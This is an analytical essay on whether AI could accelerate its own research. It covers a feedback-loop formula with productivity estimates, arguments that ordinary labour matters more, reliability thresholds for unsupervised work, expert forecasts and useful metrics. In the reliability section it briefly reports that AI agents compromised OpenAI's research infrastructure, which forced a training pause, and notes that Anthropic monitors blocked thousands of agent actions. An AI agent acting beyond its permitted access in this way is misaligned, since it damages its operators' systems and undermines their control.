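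Loop strength = r × u × c

Here r is the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1% more research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. u is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and c is the number of ECI points that better algorithms add. Each round of improvement leads to a larger one if the loop strength is above 1, and to a smaller one if it is below 1.

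Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1 and c at about 6.5, so the threshold for u is roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. To reach the threshold, Anthropic's research would have to become about 15% more productive when its staff switched to Opus 4.8.

The best available estimate is lower, at about 9% per point. Anthropic staff who tried Claude Mythos Preview reported that it made them about four times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. A gain of 15% per point over those 16 points would have made researchers roughly ten times as productive.

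The fourfold figure is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that Anthropic should explain the estimate and suggests that an outside group survey its staff. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point over the same range. Labour is also only one input to AI research, so doubling researchers' productivity does not double research effort.

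However, the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, it would equal 19% per point, above the threshold. A twofold gain over those points would equal 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

AI research could also speed up a great deal without passing the threshold. The fourfold gain implies a loop strength of about 0.56. If that strength stayed constant, algorithms would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as without the loop (1/(1 − 0.56)), assuming the same growth in research staff and research computing and a fixed amount of computing for training. A twofold gain implies a strength of 0.28, and algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's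 February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it automated all of it.

Bottlenecks could weaken the loop, because AI may make some parts of training much cheaper and leave others as expensive as before. Experiments may also become a bottleneck, since researchers with more ideas need more computing power to test them. Epoch AI calculates that if researchers and computing power were no easier to substitute for each other than workers and machines are in US manufacturing, the acceleration would end before algorithms became ten times as efficient.

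Faster AI research would be transformative only if the resulting models made important discoveries or did much more of the world's work. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in tasks that are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. AI could then become much better at improving its own training code while making little progress in messier work. But a narrow system might discover a method that lets AI learn new tasks from far fewer examples, which could spread the gains widely.

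### The argument that most value will come from ordinary work

In an Epoch AI article on broad automation, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect ordinary work to matter more than research at every stage of AI's development. They estimate that private research and development (R&D) added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, and that public R&D added about the same. Together, the two account for about 20% of growth in output per hour of work, which was about 1.9% a year. More capital per worker accounts for around half. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

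The United States also spends more on capital investment (about $5 trillion a year) than on private R&D (about $1 trillion), and about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that automating ordinary labour would add the most value. They also note that a company captures only part of the benefit of its research, which gives it less reason to use AI for research.

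Erdil and Barnett also argue that a system able to replace researchers could already replace most other workers. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that abstract reasoning is enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The other tasks require skills such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies, so they expect AI to automate many ordinary jobs before it can automate research.

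This is a strong argument against the idea that AI will replace scientists before everyone else, but a weaker one against the claim that AI can speed up science while people still do much of the work. An AI that only designs proteins doesn't need to prepare tissue samples, because a technician can do that.

The 20% figure may also understate the importance of research. Companies buy more capital partly because new technology makes it worth having, so in standard growth theory some of the growth from capital is due to the ideas behind it. Erdil and Barnett attribute half of the growth in total factor productivity to R&D. If R&D also accounted for half of the growth from capital and other sources, its share would rise from about 20% to 50%. They reply that even studies that attribute all productivity growth to R&D imply that a 1% increase in research spending raises output by only half as much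 as a 1% increase in labour.

We can use these shares to estimate how much faster research would have to go. Agrawal and colleagues would call a rise in growth from 2% to 4% transformational. If R&D now contributes 0.4 percentage points, its contribution would have to rise sixfold, to 2.4 points. If R&D accounts for half of all growth in output per hour, its contribution would have to roughly triple.

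In Benjamin Jones's model of a laboratory with a fixed budget, a sixfold speed-up requires machines to take over at least 39% of researchers' current tasks, even if they do those tasks infinitely well. A threefold speed-up requires about 15%. If the model is right, AI can transform growth through research without doing everything a scientist does, but it would have to speed up far more than a few narrow tasks. Neither calculation includes the value of longer and healthier lives beyond their effect on output.

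### Why unsupervised work needs higher reliability

An AI searching for solutions can discard its failed attempts, but one that pays invoices, advises patients or operates machinery doesn't have that protection if its mistakes take effect before anyone notices them.

Suppose that a success is worth V, an error that nobody catches in time costs L, and people catch a share d of errors before they do harm. Ignoring the cost of running and checking the AI, using it pays on average if its success rate p satisfies:

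p > (1 − d) × L / (V + (1 − d) × L)

| Cost of an uncaught error | No errors caught | 90% caught | 99% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the value of a success | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 9 times the value of a success | 90% | 47% | 8% |
| 99 times the value of a success | 99% | 91% | 50% |

An AI that succeeds half the time can be profitable even where errors are very costly, if people catch 99% of them. But if people have to repeat the work to catch the errors, automation saves no labour. Many ordinary jobs have this problem. For example, an accountant cannot tell whether a tax return is correct without going through much of it again.

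The formula uses averages, which are a poor guide when an error is irreversible. If each task carries a 0.1% risk of bankrupting a company, the company has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tasks. High profits on the successful tasks would not help after the bankruptcy.

AI companies now face this problem in their own research, because their agents work on real computer systems. In August 2026, Anthropic's monitoring software blocked only about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, but that was still over 20,000 actions. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A failed experiment would have wasted only some computing time, but here OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and it later described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models intended for deployment.

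Broad automation does not require 99% reliability everywhere. Workers can delegate a task with a 50% success rate if they can see at a glance whether the result is right. Anthropic's *Economic Research* found that Claude succeeds at most of what people ask, but less often at tasks that would take a person longer. It also found that accounting for Claude's success rate changes which jobs seem most exposed to AI. Automation is therefore likely to come first to short tasks that people can check quickly, and much later to long ones whose errors go unnoticed.

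### What experts have forecast

Forecasts about AI and research often describe different events, so they can disagree less than they seem to. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) contains one of the most precise, about whether "effective compute" will grow by a larger factor in some two-year period before 2029 than it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute measures how much more computing developers would have needed to match a newer model's performance with the older model's algorithms. Growth that fast would mean that AI achieved a year's worth of its earlier progress every four months.

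The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) gave it 8%. The question counts progress from more computing as well as better algorithms, so it could resolve as yes because companies built more data centres, even if AI contributed little to research.

Cunningham and colleagues quote a May 2026 forecast by Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gave a 60% probability that an AI "powerful enough that it could autonomously build its own successor" would exist by the end of 2028. His wording requires only that the system *could* do so, and sets no limit on cost or failed attempts. An AI could meet this condition with a low success rate, or without making progress any faster than people do.

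OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it has already reached its earlier goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not include a minimum success rate.

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI fully automates remote work. Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he meant "literally everything" that people can do remotely. His forecast and Clark's could both be right, because an AI could build its successor in 2028 and still be too unreliable in 2040 to replace every remote worker.

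### Which measures inform which route

Forecasters often use METR's time horizons for all three routes. The 50% horizon is most informative about research where results are easy to check and people can discard the failures. It would be more useful if METR also reported how often models solve tasks on repeated attempts after first failing them. METR notes that the measure records only success or failure and does not fully specify how much the agent may spend.

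The 80% horizon is a better guide to how much work people can delegate with a quick review. For unsupervised work, even 80% is often too low, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Forecasters of broad automation also need to know how many errors people catch in time and how much harm the rest do. An AI's average success rate could rise from 90% to 95% without its rare catastrophic errors becoming less frequent.

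For discoveries, the cost per verified result, including failed attempts and checking, is a more direct measure than either horizon. Epoch AI's tests of Astra on Erdős problems, for example, cost at least $44,000 per solution. The expenditure horizon is a similar measure for AI research, comparing what agents and people achieve for the same money. Forecasters could learn a lot by tracking it across several kinds of AI research, especially those without automatic scoring.

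When experts check an AI's work, the hours they spend per correct result matter more than the AI's costs. If a system's computing bill halves but its answers take twice as long to read, it may cost less per attempt and still slow down the people who use it. In AI research, the hours that staff spend directing agents and correcting their work would be more informative than how many times they intervene.

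Much of this information exists only inside AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that the existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that access to company data depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research. They also propose randomised trials to measure how much each improvement in AI raises researchers' productivity, because their estimate of the feedback loop depends most on that number.
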